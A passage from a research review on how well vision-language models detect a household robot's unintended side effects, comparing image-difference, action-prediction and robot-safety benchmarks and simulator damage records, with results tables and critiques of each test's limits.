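Both systems need someone to decide in advance which facts or objects to follow. A VLM could instead compare two frames and write down whatever changed. *VIDEAS* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt of this kind to extract the preconditions and effects of actions from robot videos. The VLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives a written description of the scene, the name of an action, and the frames from the action's start and end. The prompt instructs it to list all the states that the action changes, sorted into relations to add, relations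 to delete and properties to update.

For a robot putting a slice of toast into a toaster, the answer looks like this:

| Type of change | Entries |
|---|---|
| Add | The slice is in the toaster |
| Delete | The robot is holding the slice |
| Update | The slice's position; the state of the toaster's back slot |

A later step fills in the new values. Three people checked the effects for 135 sampled actions and judged 133 (98.5%) correct. The errors were mainly incomplete lists.

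This is a very high score for an open-ended question, but a model could write the toast answer from the name of the action alone. The human raters also judged whether the effects made physical sense for the action, not whether the answer listed every difference between the two frames. If the robot had nudged a plate, an answer that omitted the plate could still pass.

The videos contain few physical accidents because they come from successful demonstrations. Wang and colleagues use this known success to filter the VLM's answers. They apply the extracted changes one after another to the written scene, and if the task doesn't end up complete, the VLM tries again. The filter catches a missing "slice is in the toaster" but not a missing "plate moved", because the plate doesn't affect the toast. They also construct failed sequences by removing a necessary step, such as opening a washing machine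 before taking out the clothes. The simulation stops at the action that has become impossible, so these examples contain no physical accidents.

Wang and colleagues then trained small language models on the results to predict an action's effects from text. On robot programs with an unmet precondition, a model trained on the full data judged 96% correctly. When trained without the failed sequences, it judged only 48% correctly, worse than the 72% it scored before training, because it tended to predict that actions would succeed. A model trained only on tidy demonstrations might similarly learn to predict that nothing else in the room moves, though nobody tested this.

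### Recognising an action and predicting its result

In *VIDEAS*, the VLM is told which action took place. In *ActionEQA*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could infer either the action or its result. They made 8,795 multiple-choice questions from three collections of real robot recordings. For some questions, the model receives two images and chooses the action that links them. For the others, it receives one image and a named action, and chooses which of four images follows.

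The questions describe actions as a goal ("close the microwave"), as a motion in words (the axis the gripper moves along or around), or as the seven numbers of the raw command. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 34 models with 58.4%, while people scored 95.6% and guessing would score about 25%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. The table averages the published percentages across the three collections.

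| Action described as | Gemini 2.5 Pro, naming the action | Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicting the image | People, naming the action | People, predicting the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A goal | 75 | 66 | 96 | 97 |
| A motion in words | 43 | 43 | 96 | 94 |
| A raw command | 73 | 50 | 93 | 97 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.7% overall on naming the action and 53.2% on predicting the result. Across all 34 models, the gap between the two scores averaged 4.3 points. Bao and colleagues conclude that VLMs explain past actions better than they predict outcomes. This would favour identifying side effects from an "after" image over predicting them.

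Part of the gap may come from the answer options. Claude Opus 4 chose the correct raw command 73% of the time, but when the same kind of motion was described in words, it was right only 27% of the time, barely above chance. The wrong commands were made by flipping, zeroing or reordering numbers, which can produce odd values that a model could rule out without using the pictures. The nine-point gap for goals is better evidence, and goals are also closest to what the kitchen's owner would ask about.

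Adding cameras helped some models and hurt others. On goals, going from one external camera to four raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score for naming the action from 50% to 68% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 71% to 57%. Six models averaged 80% with a first-person camera, compared with 57% with an external one. The first-person camera probably helps because it shows the object the robot is handling up close, which would be less useful for finding a glass at the other end of the counter.

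Some mistakes would be serious in a side-effect report because they would appear as differences between the expected and observed states. In one example, the model hallucinated that a chocolate bar had appeared on the table between the two images, which would put a false entry in the observed state. In another, it predicted that a sponge would leave a large wet mark on a plate and based its answer on that prediction, which would put a false entry in the expected state. In a sample of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors on goals, 59% came from misperceiving the images, about equally divided between missing something and inventing something.

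The correct answer for each pair of images is one intended action, and the wrong options are other actions. No question is about an accident, so a model could answer them all correctly without detecting that the robot had also accidentally moved a sponge.

### Accidents the models had to foresee

*EXPLORE-Bench* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes accidents, but it tests prediction. A model receives a photograph of a scene and a written list of actions, and has to describe the final scene without seeing it. The scenes and actions come from first-person videos of people doing activities such as cooking and bicycle repair, and the lists average 113 small actions.

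The general score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects the description covers with how accurately it describes their properties and relations. On a sample of 100 cases, people scored 59.1 and the best model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, scored 51.7. Neither people nor models did very well, which is understandable because each scene has more than 20 objects to describe.

Having a related model predict the scene in stages within a single answer was meant to help, but it lowered the model's scores. The model wrote mainly about what had changed, tended to leave out what hadn't, and produced shorter descriptions. Giving it each group of actions in a separate turn, and requiring a complete description every time, avoided the problem. With ten actions per turn, the score for the longest lists rose from 48.0 to 51.4, but this took much more computation. An expected state that omits unchanged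 objects would be of little use for finding side effects, because a side effect disturbs objects that were expected to stay the same.

For a separate test, Yu and colleagues recorded 20 videos that end in damage, such as fallen objects, or in a hazard, such as a tap left running. They marked the key abnormal state in each video and scored predictions of that state from 0 to 5. These scenes are simpler than the others, averaging 17 actions and 9 objects.

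| | General description (0–100) | Key abnormal state (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.32 | 4.65 |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 69.94 | 3.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 70.71 | 2.84 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 66.47 | 2.74 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 68.75 | 2.54 |
| EgoThinker | 56.92 | 2.38 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 55.98 | 2.20 |
| Embodied-Reasoner | 49.28 | 1.45 |

GPT-5.2-Chat reached 87% of the human score for the general description but only 67% for the abnormal state. The models were therefore weakest on the abnormal state, which an owner would most want to know about. EgoThinker and Embodied-Reasoner both started from Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct and had extra training in first-person or physical reasoning. EgoThinker did not do much better than the original model, and Embodied-Reasoner did clearly worse. Twenty cases are too few to rank models with similar scores, but every model scored far below people.

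Both the people and the models were forecasting, although Yu and colleagues write that people easily "detect" abnormal states. These scores therefore don't measure how often a VLM overlooks a fallen object, and a model that fails to foresee a collapsing pile of books might recognise it immediately in a photograph. The two types of accident also require different abilities. Predicting a running tap mostly means noticing that the list contains an action for turning it on and none for turning it off, while predicting a fall requires some idea of what was holding the object up.

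Better forecasts would help a robot avoid accidents, but they could make a comparison after the task less useful. To find side effects, the expected state must describe what the task calls for, not what is likely to happen. If a VLM correctly predicts that the tap will still be running and uses that prediction as the expected state, the final photograph will match it, and the running tap will not appear in the report.

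## Finding every difference between two images

The models tested on EXPLORE-Bench had to predict an accident without seeing the result. A model given photographs from before and after a task can compare them instead. Computer-vision researchers have tested this skill for years, mostly outside robotics.

A complete list of the differences would be the set O from the mug kitchen example. A model would still have to pick out the robot's side effects from that list, but if it misses the tipped glass when listing the differences, it can't report the glass as a side effect later.

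Spot-the-Diff (2018) was the first dataset for describing such differences in words, according to *OneDiff* (2024). It has 13,192 pairs of frames from fixed surveillance cameras, with an average of 1.86 descriptions per pair. CLEVR-Change (2019) has 79,606 rendered pairs showing simple objects on a table, with one change per pair. Much of the later work tries to ignore false changes, which appear when the camera or the light moves but the objects don't. *Leveraging Textual Compositional Reasoning for Robust Change Captioning* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples of such methods. False changes also appear whenever a robot with a camera on its head turns.

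### Choosing one true difference

In *VDIFF-BENCH*, Wan, Zheng and Chang (2026) argue that CLEVR-Change is too easy for current models. Their benchmark, from September 2026, has 1,756 questions about 1,543 pairs of images. Each question has four options: one true difference, two false ones, and a statement that there is no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote the false options by altering a true difference, for instance by reversing its direction or applying it to a neighbouring object. A person then rewrote or discarded weak options.

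The questions cover ten kinds of change. Five are semantic, such as an object that has moved or vanished. Four are low-level, such as added noise or a shift in the colour of the whole image, and the tenth is a change to text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the eleven models on the kinds of change most relevant to a kitchen.

| Model | Position | Appeared or disappeared | Motion or pose | Replaced or resized | All ten kinds |
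|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 75.1 | 91.3 | 94.5 | 89.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 94.9 | 97.5 | 89.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.0 | 79.6 | 88.4 | 92.5 | 88.8 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision | 86.1 | 72.6 | 95.7 | 97.5 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.5 | 61.7 | 92.8 | 91.5 | 84.4 |
| Program that never sees the images | 57.6 | 61.2 | 33.3 | 35.7 | 38.2 |

Strong models usually recognise when an object has moved, like the sponge in the mug kitchen. They are worse at recognising when an object has appeared or disappeared, like a glass that has rolled behind the toaster. No model scored above 79.6% on that category.

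The last row shows the scores of a program Wan and colleagues wrote that chooses an option from its capitalisation and punctuation alone. It scored well above chance in the first two columns, and GPT-5.4 barely beat it on objects that appeared or disappeared. The models may not have used these cues, but the results in those columns are less trustworthy because the 25% chance level is too low a baseline for them.

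Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 52.5% to 70.6% on semantic changes but only 8.7% to 33.3% on low-level ones. They chose "no difference" on 51.3% to 80.9% of the low-level questions. That option is always wrong, and none of the models beat the 33.3% expected on these questions from guessing among the other three. Size alone doesn't solve the problem, since Grok 4.3, a large commercial model, scored 96.4% on motion but 5.3% on noise.

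These low-level failures matter less for side effects than they appear to from the numbers. Most of the images are photographs of faces to which software added faint noise, smoothing or a slight colour shift. In a kitchen, changes like these would usually come from the camera, and a good report would leave them out. The tendency to answer "no difference" when the evidence is faint is more worrying, and it resembles the bias towards "success" in judgments of robot tasks.

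### Why a list is harder

Suppose a question about the mug kitchen offered these options: the glass is on its side, the glass is gone, the kettle has turned round, or nothing has changed. The wording directs attention to the glass and the kettle. A model could choose the right answer even if it couldn't find the glass unprompted, and it wouldn't have to notice the drawer, the sponge or the tap. It would get full marks on this question, but if it had to list the differences without options and named only the glass, its recall would be 1/4.

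VDiff-Bench's data could be used to test whether a model can list every difference between two images. For its spot-the-difference puzzles, people listed every visible difference and a second person checked the result. One set of 12 puzzles supplied 102 questions, or more than eight per puzzle. Researchers could show a model each puzzle once, ask for all the differences, and score the answer against the full list.

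VDiff-Bench can't measure false alarms because every pair in it contains a change. The robot datasets that contain only failures have the same limitation. This matters in a real kitchen, where most objects stay where they were and a careful robot may disturb nothing.

### Omissions and inventions

A free-form list of changes can omit a real change, which lowers recall, or include one that never happened, which lowers precision. If a report omits a dripping tap, the water keeps running, whereas if it lists a drip that isn't there, the owner checks the sink unnecessarily.

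Early scoring methods can't distinguish these errors. *OmniDiff* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) collected 15,598 image pairs from 224 real scenes and 100 rendered ones, with human descriptions averaging 60 words. It scored models with word-overlap measures such as ROUGE-L. On the real scenes, GPT-4o scored 21.0 and M3Diff, a model trained on the dataset, scored 32.9. M3Diff may have found more changes, invented fewer, or learned to write like the annotators.

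*DiffCap-Bench* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that scoring by word overlap can be misleading. On an older set of edited photographs, Gemini 3 Pro scored below InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model. Such low scores arose mainly because modern models tend to answer in bulleted lists, while the reference answers are short sentences.

DiffCap-Bench uses a checklist instead. It has 1,075 pairs from sources such as web images, video frames, posters and rendered scenes, with 6.25 differences per pair on average. Wei and colleagues put the average at 1.86 for Spot-the-Diff and 2.5 for OmniDiff. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares each answer with the checklist. If L is the number of real differences, R the number described correctly, W the number mentioned but described wrongly, and I the number of inventions, then:

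recall = R / L

precision = R / (R + W + I)

hallucination rate = I / L

The table gives results for seven of the models, in percent.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.9 | 93.6 | 2.6 |
| Kimi 2.5 Thinking | 71.9 | 81.6 | 18.9 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 71.8 | 76.0 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.5 | 85.2 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 65.1 | 78.7 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 60.4 | 77.0 | 20.2 |
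| InternVL3.5-8B | 51.1 | 60.0 | 62.6 |

At these rates, for an image pair with six differences, Gemini 3 Pro would miss or misdescribe one or two and rarely report any that don't exist. InternVL3.5-8B would miss or misdescribe about three and report nearly four that don't exist.

A model that invents fewer differences doesn't always miss fewer. When Kimi 2.5 reasoned before answering, its hallucination rate halved but its recall stayed the same. The larger of the two Qwen models had higher recall but also invented more differences. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models write longer descriptions, which cover more real changes but can also include more false ones.

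Gemini 3 Pro's lead may be partly due to how Wei and colleagues made the checklists. They merged differences described by Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Qwen model, then had experts correct the result and add anything missing. A change that all three models missed is on the list only if an expert noticed it. Measured recall is therefore probably somewhat too high, especially for the models that supplied the candidates. The judge is also a Gemini model, but human experts ranked six models in almost the same order as the judge did on a sample of 100 pairs.

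The averages also combine pairs with few differences and pairs with many, so they don't show whether recall falls as more things change. *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026), which also has human descriptions, can't be used to test this because its annotators only had to find at least one difference per pair.

### One change on a web page

In *DiffSpot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid incomplete checklists by making each change in code. Their software alters one visual property of one element on a web page, such as its colour or spacing, and takes screenshots before and after. Models then list the differences they find. The benchmark has 3,900 changed pairs, divided equally into easy, medium and hard, and 500 unchanged ones. The table gives percentages for seven of the 13 models.

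| Model | Easy changes found | Hard changes found | All changes found | False alarms on unchanged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.5 | 22.7 | 40.7 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.2 | 18.6 | 36.4 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5 | 18.2 | 34.4 | 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2 | 21.8 | 31.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.8 | 12.2 | 30.5 | 0.4 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 24.5 | 9.3 | 17.1 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 9.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 0.0 |

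Gemini 3.1 Pro missed three in five changes, although it answered nearly nine in ten of VDiff-Bench's questions correctly. It did worse here partly because the changes were subtler, and presumably also because it had no answer options to choose from. Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct raised no false alarms because it reported almost no changes.

As in the ViPlan example, a small error rate can ruin a report when real changes are rare. Suppose that one run in ten leaves a single unintended change (an invented figure) and that the rates in the table apply. If a correct detection counts as a true alarm and a report on an unchanged scene as a false one, the share of true alarms for Gemini 3.1 Pro is

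(0.1 × 0.407) / (0.1 × 0.407 + 0.9 × 0.016) = 0.74

For Kimi K2.5, which finds almost as many changes, the share is only 0.24.

Photographs of real kitchens would probably produce more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues made their unchanged pairs by rendering the same page twice, so the two images should match exactly. Two photographs of an untouched kitchen would differ in noise, shadows and perhaps camera position.

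Models did much worse here, with one change per pair, than on DiffCap-Bench, with six, so the number of changes evidently isn't the main source of difficulty. Across the 13 properties that Zhang and colleagues altered, how much of the picture changed had almost no correlation with how often models found the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 87.0% of changes that moved whole rows of text, while no model found more than 26.7% of changes to a colour gradient. This pattern may not extend to kitchens, but if it does, a model might find a displaced sponge more easily than a large stain that slightly alters the colour of the counter.

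### Doors left ajar and furniture moved

Ukai and Kurita tested a narrower skill with 404 pairs of frames from first-person videos. In each pair, one object changes state, for example from slightly open to fully open. A model passes a pair only if it answers all five questions about it correctly. GPT-4o did best of the eight models, passing 10.9% of pairs, while guessing would pass 1.6%. It passed 15.8% of pairs whose images differed significantly and 3.2% of those whose images differed slightly.

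GPT-4o passed 17.4% of pairs involving positional states, such as open or closed, but only 5.6% of those involving functional states, such as on or off. In the mug kitchen, the open drawer is a positional state and the dripping tap a functional one. The pass mark is strict, and GPT-4o was right 45% of the time on the single question asking which of four changes had happened. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

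Furnished rooms are closer to what a household robot would leave behind. *Situat3DChange* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses 903 pairs of 3D scans of real indoor scenes. For each moved object, annotators experienced in working with blind people wrote a likely reason for the move, a description of it and instructions for putting the object back, plus a warning if the object had become an obstacle. A robot's owner could use a report of the robot's side effects in nearly the same format.

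The models wrote such descriptions very badly. Six open models scored between 0.9 and 5.5 out of 100 without training or examples, and the best trained model scored 13.9. For instructions on putting things back, training raised the best score from 0.4 to 30.7. The untrained models were small, and they received two panoramas from different places in the room, so even unmoved furniture appeared in different positions.

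Each question identifies the object, as in "What change happened to the table?", so the test still did not require a model to find every change. The researchers acknowledge that many subtle changes in the rooms have no label, so a model that listed everything could lose points for correct answers. They also warn that scene graphs, the kind of record REFLECT uses, can miss rotations and shifts of about 10 centimetres that people notice immediately.

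### Comparing the images earlier

One proposed explanation for missed changes is that most open VLMs encode the two images separately. The language model compares them only afterwards, when small details may already be gone. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Visual Encoders for Vision-Language Models*, published a remedy in June. They add a cross-attention step to each layer of the image encoder:

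CrossAttn(Z₂, Z₁)

Z₁ and Z₂ are the vectors for the first and second images at that layer. The model can therefore retrieve details from the "before" image while encoding the "after" image. Contrastive λ-Repformer compares its two photographs in a similar way, but only after encoding both.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with and without this step. They also trained a control with the same added layers but no access to the first image, to check whether any gain came only from the larger encoder.

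| Task and measure | Separate encoding | Larger encoder, still separate | Stateful encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four changes among 30–40 rendered objects, accuracy in % | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.7 |
| Distances and areas between dots on different screenshots, average error × 100 | 1.15 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

On the rendered objects, about a third of the gain came from the larger encoder and the rest from access to the first image. On the dots, nearly nine-tenths of the gain came from the larger encoder. Early comparison therefore accounts for only part of the difference between the first and last columns.

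The gains on real images were also modest. Accuracy at detecting a medical change between two chest X-rays rose from 86.8% to 89.2%, and a combined score for describing changes in satellite images rose from 79.6 to 80.5. On 1,400 edited images, a judge model preferred the stateful encoder's answer 209 times and the ordinary encoder's answer 171 times, with 1,020 ties.

Gemma-3-4B, which reduces every image to 256 tokens, gained the most on the rendered objects, rising from 70.0% to 77.9%. This is consistent with detail being lost before the images are compared. But the ordinary Qwen3.5-4B reached 91.1% after training on the task, so a model can still do well when it encodes the images separately.

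Another explanation is that web data rarely includes nearly identical images with captions that describe the difference, as Bai, Fan and colleagues (2025) note in *HALLUCINATION AT A GLANCE*. They built more than 50,000 training examples from edited images and added a penalty that keeps the encoder's output stable under small edits. The resulting models beat GPT-4o on the team's own test. The penalty is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' account, in which encoders already suppress too much of the difference.

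Some omissions seem to happen because a model fails to use a difference that its encoder has preserved. In Ukai and Kurita's test, models often gave the same answer for both images, such as "open cabinet" twice. Qwen2.5-VL got only 18.3% of pairs right, but this rose to 73.8% when the researchers used its relative probabilities to assign one of the two possible answers to each image. This method assumes that the images show different states, which raises chance to 50%, but the model still scored above that.

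### From puzzles to kitchens

VDiff-Bench lists no robot recordings among its sources. Its counts imply that all 201 questions about objects appearing or disappearing come from surveillance frames and cartoon puzzles. The surveillance frames are a reasonable stand-in for images from a fixed kitchen camera, although they show outdoor scenes. The cartoon puzzles test whether a model searches a crowded picture thoroughly, but drawn objects lack the shifting shadows and reflections of a real room.

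Edited photographs look more realistic, and 120 of the 158 questions about position use them. The editing software should make only the requested change, but it doesn't always. In *MinCU*, Mu, Wu and colleagues (2026) made about 13,800 edited images and discarded roughly 12.5% in the first check because the software hadn't followed the instruction or had changed something else. If a flawed pair stays in a test, a model can lose points for reporting a real difference.

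Mu and colleagues also require models to mark the changed region in both images, which would help an owner find the glass. Most models failed to both describe and locate the change accurately, even though each pair contains only one intended change.

Of these stand-ins, web pages are the least like robot scenes. They allow exact control, but a glass on its side is a much bigger change than a slightly rounder button, so DiffSpot's recall figures may be too low for large objects. DiffSpot also discards any edit that shifts other parts of the page. This keeps the answer key accurate but, like RoboFAC's collision filter, removes cases where one intended change disturbs something else.

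ActionEQA already has more suitable image pairs, which come from real robots. But its answers cover only the intended action, so people would have to label everything else that changed.

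## Tests and records of unintended harm

Benchmarks of image pairs can test whether a model lists every change, but almost none of the changes are accidents caused by a robot. Research on robot safety includes many such accidents. Some researchers show VLMs a robot in a dangerous situation and score the models' answers, and others build simulators that log what the robot breaks, moves or spills.

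### Labels and timestamps

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun et al., 2026) tested VLMs on 438 videos of household robots doing something hazardous, such as driving into a chair or putting a sealed plastic container in a microwave. Some videos come from a simulator and the rest from a video-generation model. The VLM receives two seconds of video at a time, with a timestamp printed on every frame. It briefly describes what the robot is doing, then outputs either "Safe" or the moment when the danger begins. The prompt gives examples of danger, including spilled liquids, dropped items and collisions with furniture.

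Annotators marked the moment the robot first moved towards the hazard, the last chance to intervene, and the moment of harm. The table groups six systems' answers by when the warning came and gives each group as a percentage of videos. HD-Guard, Pu and colleagues' own system, uses a small model to screen the video and passes uncertain cases to a larger one.

| Model | Too early | In time to intervene | Late, but before the harm | After the harm or never |
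|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 54 | 22 | 15 | 9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47 | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| HD-Guard | 25 | 15 | 28 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67 | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 38 | 14 | 19 | 29 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 11 | 7 | 26 | 55 |

Claude Opus 4.1 gave a warning in 94% of the videos, but in 67% of them the warning came before the hazard had begun. Every video contains a hazard, so a program that always warned at the first frame would "detect" all 438. Pu and colleagues treat early warnings as false alarms, but some may reflect disagreement about when a hazard starts, since two annotators marking the start of the same hazard differed by 1.1 seconds on average. Without harmless videos, the test can't measure how often a model would warn about a robot that was doing nothing wrong.

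The mildest hazards are those that need no medical treatment or cost less than 100 yuan (about $14) to put right, which would usually include a broken drinking glass. In 48% of these cases, GPT-5.1 called the scene safe and didn't mention the key object in its reasoning. It sometimes missed the hazard even when it recognised the objects. In the microwave video, it named both the container and the microwave, praised the gentle placement and called the action safe.

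Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, asked three open models only to label the current moment as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The models (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision) had 7 to 8 billion parameters. They received between 2 and 32 recent frames and, in some conditions, readings from the robot's motion and distance sensors. The 25 recordings, totaling 34,912 frames, were of mobile robots moving among people and obstacles.

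None of the 96 combinations of model, input and number of frames recognised more than 15 of the 1,419 unsafe frames (1.06%). Overall accuracy does not reveal this failure. Qwen2.5-VL reached 73.4% at best, but a program that always answered "safe" would have scored about 71.6%, because that share of the frames was safe.

The models did better at warning in advance. The unsafe frames belong to 86 events, and Farooq and colleagues checked whether a model had answered "potentially unsafe" before each event. A warning counted as actionable if it came during the last five seconds in which the robot still had enough time to stop.

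| Model and input | Actionable | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 frames | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 frames | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 6 frames and sensors | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |

With six frames, InternVL warned before 84 of the 86 events. Farooq and colleagues suggest that signs of danger are often visible before contact, while the contact itself may be blurred or hidden from the camera. But this count doesn't include false alarms. InternVL's overall accuracy with six frames was 54%, well below that of always answering "safe", so it probably warned far too often.

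The labelling also partly explains the very low recall. The correct answers came from distance sensor readings, with different limits for each robot. Passing 55 centimetres from a person counts as unsafe in one set of recordings and as potentially unsafe in another. Farooq and colleagues left these limits out of the prompt so that the models couldn't simply apply the labelling rule, but no model could have inferred the limits from the pictures.

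Both tests require a judgment while the robot is still moving. A report after the task is easier because the final picture already shows the glass on its side, but it would also need more than a single label or timestamp.

### Being told what to watch for

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests VLMs on choosing actions instead of labels. It has 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 safety risks. At each step, the VLM receives several camera views, the task, a list of objects and its previous actions, and chooses the robot's next action. For example, the task might be to put an apple on a plate that turns out to be dirty when the robot opens the cabinet.

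Each risk has a condition and a time at which the simulator checks it. For example, the plate must be clean before the apple goes on it, and the stove must be off at some point after the robot has used it. Checking only the final scene would pass a robot that put the apple on the dirty plate and wiped up afterwards. Comparing photographs from before and after the task would miss this mistake too.

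Lu and colleagues varied how much help the prompt gave, from a general reminder to consider hazards, to an instruction to identify the risks before planning, to the exact safety conditions. The table gives the percentage of relevant conditions each model met. The last column comes from a separate test in which, before it began, the model described the hazards it expected.

| Model | General reminder | Identify the risks first | Exact conditions given | Hazards named beforehand |
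|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5 | 78.5 | 92.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.6 | 74.0 | 87.6 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 69.1 | 91.2 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.8 | 66.0 | 89.3 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 42.0 | 67.9 | 82.7 | 42.7 |

The models could deal with most hazards once the prompt named them, so the main difficulty was recognising them unprompted. Naming the hazards helped most with precautions, such as cleaning the plate first. GPT-4o took 16.7% of the necessary precautions when given a general reminder and 94.1% when the prompt stated the exact conditions. Switching off the stove is easier because the model can work out from its own list of actions that the stove is on, whereas the plate's condition appears only in the pictures. The percentages aren't perfectly comparable, since a condition counts only if the robot reaches the risky step, and the prompts changed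 how often that happened.

Asking for risks first also lowered GPT-4o's task success from 81.3% to 53.8%, while the share of tasks it completed safely stayed at 33.8%. With the exact conditions, it completed 76.3% of tasks overall and 67.5% safely, assuming the second figure is also a share of all tasks.

The test in the last column comes closest to a free list. GPT-4 compares each model's description with the known risks, and the models tested named between 25% and 66% of them. Because the test measures only recall, wrong entries don't lower the score, and a model that listed every danger in a typical home could score very well. Like the abnormal cases in EXPLORE-Bench, the test also measures forecasting. The model receives pictures from before the robot acts, so it can't report whether a predicted harm, such as a stove that might stay on, actually happened.

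Marking each visible object with a box raised the share of hazards that models named by 13.5 percentage points on average, and from 47.8% to 65.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most models did worse when their own description of the scene was added. Lu and colleagues think such descriptions leave out the exact spatial relations that make a scene dangerous. The boxes may have helped by drawing attention to objects the task doesn't mention. A search for side effects also has to cover those objects, so boxes may improve reports made after the task too.

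### What a simulator can record

A simulator doesn't have to recognise a broken glass in a picture, since it already stores the forces on every object. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, use this information to give each object a health value, which starts at 100 and falls towards 0 as the object takes damage:

health now = health one step ago − (impact or pressure damage + heat or cold damage + liquid damage)

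For impact and pressure, the software separates the contact forces on an object into a part along the direction of its acceleration, F∥, and a part at right angles to it, F⊥. A sudden knock mostly produces the first and a steady squeeze the second. The damage in one time step is

damage = Λ × max(αF∥ + βF⊥ − threshold, 0)

The weights α and β set how sensitive the object is to knocks and squeezes, and Λ sets how quickly damage builds up above the threshold. In an invented example, a glass has a threshold of 20 newtons, α = 1 and Λ = 2. A knock with F∥ = 35 and no sideways force lowers its health by 2 × (35 − 20) = 30 points, from 100 to 70. A 15-newton push does no damage. Heat and cold damage depend on how far the temperature is outside a safe range, and liquid damage depends on how much liquid touches the object. An object with several parts, such as a cabinet with a drawer, has the health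 of its most damaged part.

Balaji and colleagues displayed these values as health bars to people controlling a simulated robot. One bar showed damage to a wine bottle that had fallen behind the furniture, out of the camera's view. The owner of a kitchen would need a report much like this, but the health bars depend on information available only in simulation. On a real robot, the researchers had to look for broken objects and spills themselves.

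Health measures only damage, so it doesn't register other changes, such as a sponge being pushed across the counter. The thresholds are also approximations that someone has to set for each object, and one of the two simulators that Balaji and colleagues used doesn't model liquids or heat.

In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) record an object collision in a run if any object other than the target moves by more than 1 centimetre or turns by more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). They record a furniture collision if the robot presses on fixed furniture with a sustained force of more than 10 newtons. They chose these rules because counting every contact would treat a 2-millimetre nudge the same as a sweep that knocks a cup off the table.

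One study tested three robot policies on 80 tasks in simulated kitchens, an office and a study, with and without clutter. In the cluttered scenes, software placed 6 to 15 extra objects where the robot's arm would normally pass.

| Policy | Object collisions, clean | Object collisions, cluttered | Furniture collisions, clean | Furniture collisions, cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
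| X-VLA | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| π0.5 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The figures are shares of runs with at least one such collision. A large increase was expected, because the clean scenes have little to knock over and the added objects were deliberately in the way. It is more surprising that six obstacles, as many things as an ordinary kitchen counter often holds, were enough to roughly triple the overall collision rate for the two policies that Li and colleagues examined by amount of clutter. The rate rose only slightly between six and fifteen obstacles.

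*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks simulated robot runs against written rules. Some rules must hold throughout a run, such as not dropping or toppling anything. Others set an order, such as not lifting a jar until its lid is closed. Software converts each rule into a small state machine that follows the simulation step by step and switches permanently to "violated" when the robot breaks the rule. This records which rule the robot broke and when, without any judgment by a language model.

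*HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) defines 36 harm events for ten simulated hospital chores. Examples include leaving a surgical instrument off its tray, leaving a fridge door open and moving too close to a person. But 32 of them restate conditions already in the robot's instructions. If the instructions require a closed fridge, for example, leaving it open is an unmet goal rather than a side effect. A harm event also fails the current sub-task and ends the run, so no run can include one and still finish the chore. Jena and colleagues haven't yet analysed the events. Their first results cover 15 of 60 planned runs, with Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6.1 models choosing the robot's actions. Two of the 15 runs completed all five sub-tasks.

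Applied to the mug kitchen, the first three kinds of record would include the following:

| Side effect | Health value | Movement and force limits | Rule against dropping or toppling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass tipped over | Only if it hits something hard enough | Yes | Yes |
| Drawer left open | Only if the arm forces it | Only if the arm presses on it with more than 10 N | No |
| Sponge pushed aside | No | Yes, if it moves more than 1 cm | No |
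| Tap left dripping | Only if the water damages something | No | No |

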